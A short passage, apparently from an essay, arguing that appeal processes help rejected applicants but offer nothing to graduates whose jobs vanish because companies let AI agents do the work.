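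Appeals help people who know that a decision concerned them. Rejected applicants, for example, will get a notice and can ask for reasons. But when companies stop advertising jobs because agents now do the work, graduates looking for those jobs have no decision to appeal and no overseer to write to.
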